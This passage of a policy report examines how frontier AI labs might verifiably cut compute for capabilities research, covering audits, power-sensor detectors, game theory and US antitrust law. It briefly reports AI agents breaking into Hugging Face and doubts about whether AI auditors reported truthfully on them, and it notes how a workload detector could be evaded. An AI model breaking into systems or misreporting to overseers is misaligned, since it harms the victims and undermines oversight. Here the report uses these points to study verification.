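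| Embedded evaluators | Whether projects match their descriptions, and how the lab works day to day | Anthropic has committed to them |
| Outside auditors | Whether logs agree with invoices, leases and contracts | Six companies have agreed to hire auditors, for a different purpose |
| Technical verification | Whether chips are running the declared jobs | Experiments and pilots |

Self-reporting is more useful than it may seem. Larsen and Dean expect a chief executive and board who must publish a compute allocation to order their own checks, so they can be very sure it is true. Whether they do depends on the penalties for a false statement. Self-reporting also does little to guard against executives who mean to deceive, or a group of employees who hide a project from their superiors.

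Employees are best placed to notice violations. Baker and colleagues compare six approaches and describe only whistleblower programmes as ready to implement. Staff could in principle expose any kind of violation, but how well this works depends on how many people a violation requires and how loyal they are. Automation weakens this check because projects carried out by AI agents need fewer people who might report them.

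Staff also have to believe they can speak safely. Suppose a lab fires a safety researcher who has been talking to an outside evaluator. The lab says the researcher mishandled confidential information, and the researcher says talking to the evaluator was part of the job.

Outsiders might be unable to tell whether the lab's account or the researcher's is right, but a cautious colleague will say less in either case. Staff can lose their jobs for telling an evaluator something in the wrong way if the lab is right, or for doing the work they were hired to do if the researcher is. A lab that wanted rivals to count its staff as a check would have to state in writing beforehand what employees may tell an auditor and through which channel, and let someone outside the company decide whether they had overstepped.

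Evaluators working inside a lab would rely less on anyone's willingness to come forward. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team from an organisation such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's training process and its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. He committed Anthropic to it unilaterally and asked governments to require it of competitors.

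His precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators are in a somewhat weaker position, since bank supervisors act for a regulator with legal powers and METR has only the access that a company grants it. His outline doesn't mention compute accounts, although people with employee-like access would be well placed to notice if a "safety" project was really a training experiment.

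Auditors would also have a great deal of text to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, where the OpenAI agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments on their own message board. The small METR team had to use AI to read them, which cost roughly $400,000, and still doubted whether the AI's reports about the agents were truthful. The team also had to ask repeatedly for faster access to OpenAI's models, and its limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. That investigation covered one incident, whereas a compute audit would cover all of a company's work every two weeks. Such an audit could hardly let the audited company decide how quickly the auditors may read.

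Sampling makes the auditor's work manageable. Suppose the million-chip company disguised 60,000 H100-equivalents of capabilities research within its 110,000 for non-capabilities research. If the 30 sampled projects were drawn from that pool in proportion to compute, about 16 would be disguised. Splitting the disguised research into hundreds of small projects wouldn't lower that number. The auditor's difficulty would be recognising a disguised project, and a page of description is much weaker evidence than access to the code and the people who wrote it.

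On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), including the risk that they break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator should also assess it, and a board committee should oversee everyone involved. None of these terms, including the outside audit, concerns how a company divides its compute. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump described it as morally binding.

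The signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) added dates to their commitments on 3 December. They agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

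The accord could still help a compute arrangement. A company that already has an outside auditor could add compute to the auditor's contract. Nvidia's sales records would help establish how many of its chips each lab has, but not how many Google or Amazon chips. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, so an auditor would need separate access to the records of two large cloud providers. This bookkeeping needs no new technology, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. It is better at finding missing chips than mislabelled research, because invoices don't show how a company used the chips it bought.

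Technical verification aims to check the work itself without exposing a lab's secrets. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds: security features in AI chips that could record what the chips do, network taps that could copy data passing between chips, and sensors that could measure physical signals such as power use. They expect operators could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress, and some existing chips may need replacing.

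*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the sensor approach by recording the electric current a GPU drew over 23.4 hours. Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted activity (inference and idling, in this test) and had it flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden training with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

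The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, a company with a million chips would generate more than 110,000 false alarms an hour, so auditors would need some way to combine signals across chips. If the operator secretly ran training while the detector was learning what permitted work looks like, the detector could later miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. The test also treated all inference as permitted, which a compute cap would not. A sensor that separates training from inference would not show whether the inference was serving customers or producing training data.

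*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two larger pilots that are under way. Amodo is building a system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips that combines network taps with recomputation, which means rerunning recorded work to see whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including failures.

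None of these devices can find a data centre that nobody has told the inspectors about. A reader raised this objection to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking compute between rival states. Its author agreed that the problem was very important but left it out of scope, and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

### Assurance between companies and between states

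A treaty would need much stronger evidence than a voluntary arrangement among American labs would. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, observe that whether countries can reach an agreement may depend on whether they can verify it. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work against a state determined to conceal what it is doing, which can build a data centre in secret and silence the people who know about it. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow countries to switch them back on.

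Cheating is harder for companies to hide, because they rent computing power from one another, answer to financial auditors and courts, and employ people who often move to a competitor. They also risk less by trusting a rival, because a lab that discovers cheating can return to full speed at once and loses only the lead the rival built up in the meantime. The evidence therefore has to reveal large violations fairly quickly, but it doesn't have to reveal every violation.

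If Larsen and Dean's 6 percent refers to a share of a company's total compute, it gives a rough idea of what "large" would mean. The cut in their example, from 66 to 20 percent on capabilities, would be clear even with a six-point error. But a reported cut from 60 to 50 percent might really be a cut from 60 to 56. At their proposed cap of 15 percent, a company that hid another six points would have 40 percent more compute for capabilities research than its rivals believed.

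Companies could reduce their compute gradually, each watching whether the others do the same. Small cuts are the easiest to offer but also the hardest to verify, so an honest lab could lose patience with a rival that had kept its word. A single large cut would be much easier to confirm, but the first company to make one would give up far more compute before it saw whether anyone followed.

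## Why would a lab hold back when its rivals might not?

The first lab to cut its research slows its own progress whether or not others follow. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. Publishing compute figures can change what a lab expects to happen if it races, though it doesn't remove the temptation.

### One round

Suppose two labs each decide whether to hold capabilities research to a low share of compute (restrain) or run it at full speed (race). The illustrative numbers below combine everything a lab cares about, including money, standing and safety.

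| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab restrains | Lab 4, rival 4 | Lab 0, rival 5 |
| Lab races | Lab 5, rival 0 | Lab 1, rival 1 |

If the rival holds back, the lab gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the rival races, the lab gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the lab in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 4. Disclosure can't help in a single round, because both labs have already chosen by the time anyone reads the report.

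The table assumes that a lab would rather race alone than restrain alongside its rival, but some lab leaders might prefer joint restraint. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. A chief executive who took that seriously enough might value racing alone at 3, because the lab's own haste could cause the disaster. Such a lab would restrain whenever it was confident that its rival would too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and honest disclosure solves most of the problem in it.

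Public statements don't reveal which game the labs are playing. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* notes that both Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, have said they would prefer a slower pace if the labs could coordinate it. A lab in an assurance game would mean this, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could say it too and then race.

### Many rounds, with a delay

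Now suppose the labs face this choice every month, with no fixed last month. Each restrains itself until it sees the other breach the deal, then races permanently. A lab considering cheating has to weigh a few months of advantage against a long period in which both labs race.

How a lab weighs present and future payoffs depends on its discount factor, d, the value it places on a payoff next month relative to the same payoff now. At d = 0.9, a payoff one month away counts for 90 percent as much as one now, and a payoff one year away for 28 percent. A lab may have a low d because it is impatient, or because it thinks the race may end by next month, leaving no future cooperation to protect.

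Call the payoff from breaching alone T, from mutual restraint R and from mutual racing P. A lab that restrains forever receives R every month, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. If a rival notices a breach only after k months, the breaching lab receives T for k months and P from then on. Its total is

[T(1 − dᵏ) + P·dᵏ] / (1 − d)

Restraint is at least as good as breaching when R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + P·dᵏ, which rearranges to

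dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The right-hand side is the ratio of what a lab gains by cheating to what it loses when the cheating ends. With T = 5, R = 4 and P = 1, it equals 0.25. The table gives dᵏ for several delays.

| Delay before rivals see a breach | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.949 | 0.707 |
| One month | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Three months | 0.729 | 0.125 |
| One year | 0.282 | 0.0002 |

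At d = 0.9, quarterly reports are easily frequent enough, and annual ones are just frequent enough. At d = 0.5, the longest tolerable delay is exactly two months, so monthly reports work but quarterly ones don't. A lab might discount the future this steeply if it thought a decisive lead was near, with an even chance each month that the race would end before the next.

This supports the two-week schedule that Larsen and Dean suggest. However, k measures the whole time between the start of a breach and the rival's response, so it also includes the audit, any dispute over the findings, and the time needed to move chips back from customers to research. Two weeks between reports and a six-week dispute with the auditor would already use up the two months.

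Under this condition, voluntary restraint is hardest to sustain late in the takeoff, because a decisive lead is closer and d is lower. This is also when the AI Futures Project values delay most.

An auditor may also miss a breach that a lab has hidden in its figures. Suppose each monthly report has a probability q of exposing it. The same comparison then gives

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / [d(R − P)]

With the same payoffs, the auditor needs about a 4 percent chance of catching a breach each month if d = 0.9, and 33 percent if d = 0.5. A fairly weak audit could therefore deter patient labs, but it would do much less to deter labs that expected to win within a few months.

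### Head starts, false alarms and first moves

The calculation assumes that a lab loses its whole advantage once its rival responds. In practice, it would keep the better model it had trained by then. If that head start raised its payoff after discovery from 1 to 3, the threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. Quarterly reports would still be enough at d = 0.9, but at d = 0.5 even monthly reports would barely be enough. If the head start raised the payoff to 4 or more, no reporting schedule could deter cheating, because the lab would be at least as well off after discovery as if it had never cheated. An intelligence explosion could make a lead of a few weeks that valuable.

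Labs also start from different positions. For a lab in second place, mutual restraint may mean staying second. If it values mutual restraint at 2, its threshold is 0.75, and quarterly reports narrowly fail to sustain restraint even at d = 0.9. The same schedule might be adequate for the leader.

More frequent reporting also raises the chance that the arrangement ends by mistake. Suppose each report has a 5 percent chance of wrongly suggesting a breach, and one such report ends the arrangement. Over two years, the chance of an accidental collapse would be 34 percent with eight quarterly reports and 93 percent with 52 reports, one every two weeks. Labs could wait for a second bad report before responding, but they would then respond more slowly to real breaches. They could also respond in proportion, for example by adding five points to their own research share when a rival appears to have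 added five, and reversing the increase once the rival does. Mistakes would then do less damage, but the penalty for cheating would also be smaller.

If more than two labs take part and one breaks the deal, the others must either race, which ends the deal for everyone, or tolerate the breach. Each may prefer that another lab respond. This gives a small or trailing lab some room to cheat, since the leaders might not abandon a useful deal over its breach.

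Even if the condition holds, restraint may never begin, because a lab that expects its rivals to race forever does best by racing too. The forum post proposes starting with small steps. Labs would delay their next release by two weeks, then lengthen the minimum gap between releases by another two weeks after each major release, up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. The post's precedent is nuclear arms control, where the New START treaty gave the United States and Russia seven years to come down to its limits.

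Small steps make it safer to go first, but they do less to discourage cheating, because they shrink the benefits of cooperating as well as the gains from cheating.

### Could more information make the race worse?

Information helps labs respond to a breach sooner. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make a disaster more likely.

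Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins the race. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is higher, capability matters more and teams gain relatively less by skimping on safety.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

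When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins, but its safety level depends on its lead. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team no longer gains enough from winning to justify taking more risk. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. Teams that didn't know the race was this close would have no particular reason to reduce safety so much.

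The formulas in the paper give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Total ignorance is safest in every row, but AI labs can't return to it because they already know a good deal about their own models and can test their rivals' public ones. The relevant comparison for them is between the last two columns. Learning about rivals barely changes the danger in the first and third rows, reduces it slightly in the second and nearly triples it in the fourth. Armstrong and colleagues note that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters less.

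Compute reports would mainly disclose what a lab is doing. By contrast, teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how capable they are, but no team sees another's safety level before the race ends. The model also has only one round, so teams cannot reward restraint or respond to a breach, as the repeated game requires. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and that teams that coordinate might agree to take fewer risks than they would alone.

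The distinction is real but imperfect. A rival that knows a lab's total compute can use the published research share to calculate the lab's research compute and estimate roughly how fast it is likely to improve. Descriptions of individual projects could reveal more. A first round of reports might also show that one lab was using far more compute for research than anyone had assumed, and its rivals might then increase their own research. The concern applies more strongly to IFP's recommendation that companies publish how far they have automated their research. That would be close to publishing capabilities, and a lab that learned it was only slightly behind might decide to take more risks.

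These are reasons to report the allocation in broad categories, with enough detail for an auditor to check it but as little as possible about methods and unreleased models. Rivals would then have to rely more on the auditor and less on their own reading of the evidence.

### Customers, staff and investors

Much of what a lab stands to gain from racing or holding back is commercial, and compute that moves to customers can earn money. In Larsen and Dean's example, customer compute grows by a factor of about 2.5. If each chip handled as much traffic as before, prices could fall by about 60 percent before revenue dropped below its starting level. The AI Futures Project set a high minimum share of compute for outside customers partly so that companies could keep earning while they slowed down.

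Customers might not buy that much more, particularly if every lab expanded its service at the same time. Thompson (2026), however, argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that AI agents create a genuine need for all the computing power that companies are building, because they carry out long tasks that use enormous numbers of tokens.

But revenue depends on staying competitive, and customers may find it easy to leave. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Thompson that the company uses one "harness" (the software that turns a model into a working agent) with many models. It can switch between its own models, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and open-weight models, which anyone can download. A lab that slowed down alone might therefore sell more for a few months and then lose much of the business to a competitor with a better model. If all the labs slowed down, each model would stay competitive for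 longer and earn back more of what it cost to train. On this account, the commercial payoffs rank in roughly the same order as those in the table of one round.

A lab that falls behind may also lose staff. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that competing labs make top engineers eight- or nine-figure offers. A researcher whose experiments have to wait for chips has more reason to accept one. Other employees may prefer to work for a lab that restrains itself, and the July letter suggests there are many of them, at least at Anthropic. But the signatories wanted coordination, so they might not welcome a unilateral cut by their own employer.

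Investors have paid for growth. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. According to Karpf, Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to go public. A company that makes such a claim will struggle to explain to investors why it is slowing work on its next product.

There is a little evidence that investors will accept some restraint. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on 30 November. The company had just announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei's announcement also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier companies generally, so investors may have been responding to the chance that competitors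 would slow down too. One morning's trading is at most evidence that a short delay needn't alarm the market.

Governments could also change labs' incentives. IFP's conditional plan would reward restraint, while Leicht warns that racing could backfire. If AI progress frightens politicians, they may shut down labs, ban new models or take control of who may build them. He thinks pacing could be good policy even for people who want rapid progress, since it might keep the industry slow enough to avoid a crackdown.

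In the repeated game, this threat lowers P, the payoff from mutual racing. If labs expected a crackdown severe enough to reduce P from 1 to −3, the threshold would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and quarterly reports would just suffice even at d = 0.5. Public opinion makes the threat somewhat more credible. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll which found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. But the threat works only if labs believe their restraint will affect what the government does. A lab that expects a crackdown whatever it does may decide to get as far ahead as possible first.

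### Who gains from which kind of pacing

Labs that agree to slow down can still disagree about how, because each method hurts some of them more than others. Leicht sorts the methods into three types and would combine them in sequence. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into improving AI. Safety gates require a company to meet a safety standard before it develops its models further. Speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress at a time.

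Leicht thinks input limits have become popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, though he also considers them fairly easy to game. Such limits suit a company that is better at distributing AI than at inventing it. Mark Zuckerberg attracted interest by suggesting that Meta might move more compute from research to inference. Leicht says cynics might reply that Meta has generally been better at deploying mediocre products than at producing breakthroughs. He hears something similar from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who is sceptical of recursive self-improvement and would rather see compute go into products.

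A percentage cap also favours whoever owns the most chips. At 15 percent, a lab with two million H100-equivalents could use 300,000 for capabilities research, while a lab with 500,000 could use only 75,000. The smaller lab could no longer try to catch up by putting nearly all its chips into research. It might reasonably ask for an absolute cap instead, which the larger lab would have good reason to refuse.

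Safety gates probably favour companies with large safety teams and experience of outside testing. Karpf accuses Amodei of supporting regulation only when it gives Anthropic an advantage, such as rules requiring every company to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. Some supporters of pacing also have doubts about gates. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, examines a version in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows how to make that case for a model capable of serious harm, so Westover expects the auditors to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy commercial pressure. Companies might then continue dangerously with the auditors' approval.

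A limit on how fast the most advanced models can improve would bind the leader first, and followers would gain if they could keep advancing until they caught up. A limit on each company's own rate of progress would instead preserve the leader's advantage. A lab that campaigns for pacing in general may therefore oppose the version its rivals would accept.

### Is it business strategy?

Critics see the calls for restraint as part of this contest. When Anthropic called in June for the option of a coordinated slowdown, it had just filed confidentially to go public and had recently raised money at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who didn't think the call was genuine. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology complained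 that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". On this view, warnings about self-improving AI advertise the product and invite regulation that the leading company can help to shape.

Giansiracusa also said there was zero chance of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. By September, Musk and Altman had both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, though a favourable response is easy to give. Giansiracusa's scepticism about motives could be right even if that prediction is wrong.

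Karpf takes a different view. He thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and will be open to revision as soon as they get in its way. He is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside a lab without a regulator behind them. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

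Thompson also accepts that the concern is genuine. But he argues that slower progress would ease several business problems that rapid model improvement has created, and that the extra time would be strategically useful to the frontier labs.

Amodei has replied to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture by pointing to Anthropic's record. He says the company has devoted a substantial part of its efforts to AI risks and has tried to put "prudence over profit". Its aim has been to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that labs compete on safety as well. Because this strategy depends on safety being good business, Amodei wouldn't regard a commercial benefit as evidence of bad faith. His reply doesn't address Karpf's point about what happens when prudence and profit conflict.

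In a voluntary arrangement, a lab's motive for holding back matters less than what it would do if its position changed. Rivals can rely more easily on a lab that profits from restraint than on one that loses by it. But the profit may depend on being ahead. Competitors know that a leader that favours restraint this year could lose interest after falling to second place.

Rivals could learn more about a lab's intentions from actions that put it at a disadvantage than from essays. If a lab cut its research share before anyone else, and kept it low while a competitor gained on it, that would be good evidence that it meant what it said. Slowing down only when its rivals did would be weaker evidence, though the repeated game requires no more than that. Customers might also wonder why the lab was slowing down. The forum post that proposed longer gaps between releases recommended that labs spend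 the extra time on visible safety checks, partly so that the delay wouldn't look like a cartel holding back its products.

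## Does competition law allow it?

Competition law is strictest about agreements between rivals to sell less or to stop improving their products. A company has much more freedom to make the same decisions alone, even if it watches its competitors first. A lab that wants others to slow down therefore has a legal reason to publish what it is doing and let them decide for themselves how to respond. But companies can also reach an agreement through public announcements, and four subscribers to AI services have already accused the labs of doing so.

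### Agreeing and imitating

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then point to a competitive benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restraint would have produced it. But courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output "per se", without considering the reasons for them, because such agreements rarely do any good. Customers who prove a violation can recover three times what they lost.

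Under either rule, the plaintiff has to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because the companies would have behaved the same way if each had decided on its own not to expand. Copying a rival is also lawful in itself. Economists use the same repeated game that might sustain restraint on compute to explain how companies keep prices high without speaking to one another.

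Plaintiffs don't need a signed document to prove an agreement, though. They can combine parallel behaviour with other evidence, such as a company doing something that would have hurt it unless its rivals did the same. Lab employees' July open letter provides some of this evidence, since it described intense pressure not to slow down alone. A lab's best answer would be that disclosure had changed its interests. It could argue that it cut its research without needing a promise from anyone, because it expected to see any rival racing ahead in time to respond.

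### Could labs simply agree to pause?

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies these rules to Alaga and Schuett's designs for coordinated pausing. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because each lab decides for itself. A formal agreement commits competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it as a plain limit on output and condemn it per se. Felstead finds it easier to defend the version in which each lab contracts separately with an outside auditor, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products, much as a direct agreement would.

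In his analysis, a pause works better if labs commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish defectors. But each of these steps also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

The labs might lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so a defendant couldn't argue that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But he doubts that a lab's lawyers would want to spend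 years litigating the question.

Professional bodies have sometimes fared better. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), a dental association said its limits on advertising protected patients from misleading claims, and the Supreme Court called for a fuller examination of those limits. An association of AI engineers could similarly argue that a rule against building unsafe systems protects customers, who can't easily judge the risks. The argument fits a compute cap poorly, because companies rather than professionals would adopt the cap, and its purpose is to reduce how much development they do.

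A lab's unilateral promise can also become an agreement when the lab carries it out. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements".

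### Sharing information

Compute reports raise a separate issue, because competitors can break the law by exchanging sensitive information even if they never agree on output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists this concern alongside output restriction, price fixing and market allocation. Courts generally apply the rule of reason to information exchanges, so whether the reports are legal would depend on their details.

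US agencies used to publish "safety zones" for information exchanges they wouldn't challenge. Some of these were in healthcare policy statements that the agencies have since withdrawn (DLA Piper, 2026). Under those statements, a survey of prices or costs was safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed. No provider could account for more than a quarter of any statistic, and it had to be impossible for readers to identify any provider's figures.

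A compute report would fail most of these conditions. Larsen and Dean want fresh figures every two weeks from a handful of named companies, because rivals can't respond to old, anonymous averages. In the labs' favour, the reports would be public, and customers, investors and regulators would have their own uses for them, whereas the healthcare rules dealt with surveys that competitors might otherwise have kept among themselves.

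Labs would face less legal risk if each decided separately to publish. If they agreed on the format, the schedule and who had to take part, that would be an agreement to exchange information, and a plaintiff would only have to show that it harmed competition. Having an auditor collect the figures wouldn't remove that risk. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Justice Department recently filed statements in two cases about competitors sharing information through a third-party benchmarking service, including one over turkey prices.

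### Does publicity cure the problem?

The closest American precedent concerns airline fares. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, a clearing house that collected fares and distributed them to airlines and travel agents' booking systems at least once a day. An airline could file a higher fare with a "first ticket date" weeks away. Travellers couldn't buy tickets at that fare yet, but competitors could see it and file the same increase. If a competitor didn't match it, the first airline could postpone or withdraw the increase. The department also alleged that airlines used codes attached to the fares to link different routes, so that one airline could offer to end a discount on one route if a competitor ended a discount on another.

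The department argued that this amounted to negotiation. The filings were of little use to travellers, since the proposed fares often changed before anyone could pay them. The airlines settled, and consent decrees in 1993 and 1994 largely stopped them from announcing fare increases this way. No court decided whether the filings had formed an illegal agreement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can act even when companies have made no agreement. It has used its power against "unfair methods of competition" to pursue companies that only invited a rival to collude.

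In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, one of only two American publishers of coupon inserts in Sunday newspapers, told analysts on a conference call that the company would stop trying to win back market share and would raise its prices. The executive added that Valassis would return to the price war if its rival went after its customers. The FTC considered this far more detail than investors needed, and Valassis settled in 2006. In 2010 the FTC reached a similar settlement with U-Haul, whose chairman had said on an earnings call that the company would keep its truck-rental rates up for a time so that its competitor Budget could follow. The FTC also accused U-Haul of approaching Budget privately.

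Anyone could have listened to those calls, so speaking in public is not a complete defence. But both companies settled, so the cases are better evidence of what the FTC will challenge than of what a court would find illegal. Both cases also concerned prices, where the harm to customers is easier to see.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 applies the same idea to AI. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

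The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's September essay was the offer and the other leaders' favourable replies were the acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between labs. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as proof of intent.

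The plaintiffs would have to show what the labs agreed to do, but welcoming an essay commits a company to very little. Lehane's statement may be more useful to them, because it suggests there were private discussions whose contents they could demand to see.

The plaintiffs' complaint also leaves room for the kind of arrangement this report examines. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint, but not to companies deciding individually to slow down for safety or asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

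### Three statements a lab might publish

*"We use 20% of our compute for capabilities research."* This is the safest of the three statements because the lab is reporting a fact about its own business and asking nothing of anyone. It would still give competitors useful information, so a plaintiff might argue that a series of such reports made coordination easier. That case would be difficult without evidence that the labs had agreed to publish the reports.

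*"We will cut to 15%."* Companies often announce investment plans, and a lab can explain this one to customers who expect more capacity and investors who expect a different budget. The airlines also announced future plans, but they could withdraw a fare before selling any tickets at it. The lab's statement would look less like the start of a negotiation with competitors if it gave a firm date and the cut went ahead whatever they did. If the lab kept changing the date or target as rivals published theirs, the statement would look more like bargaining. The lab could avoid most of this risk by making the cut first and disclosing it in its next report.

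*"We will cut to 15% if our rivals do"* has much the same structure as the Valassis call, but concerns research instead of prices. The FTC could treat it as an invitation to collude even if no rival answered. If a rival did answer by cutting its own share, a plaintiff could cite *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). In that case, the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had each gone along with a proposal they knew the others had also received. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if others verifiably did so is a looser version, without a percentage or a date.

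Unfortunately, the third statement is also the most useful for coordination. A lab willing to restrain itself alongside its rivals has to let them know. It could follow a conditional policy without announcing it and let competitors infer the policy from its reports, but they would need several reports and might guess wrong. A better alternative is to address the condition to the government: "We would support a law that held every frontier lab to 15%." American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition. This protection covers only the request, so the labs couldn't start observing the cap together while they waited for an answer.

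### More service now, slower improvement later

The labs could argue that a compute shift doesn't limit output. In Larsen and Dean's example, compute for customers more than doubles. Customers could get more answers, probably at lower prices, whereas a cartel normally makes them pay more for less. Courts are also reluctant to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, and they have little experience with competitors who agree to serve more customers and do less research.

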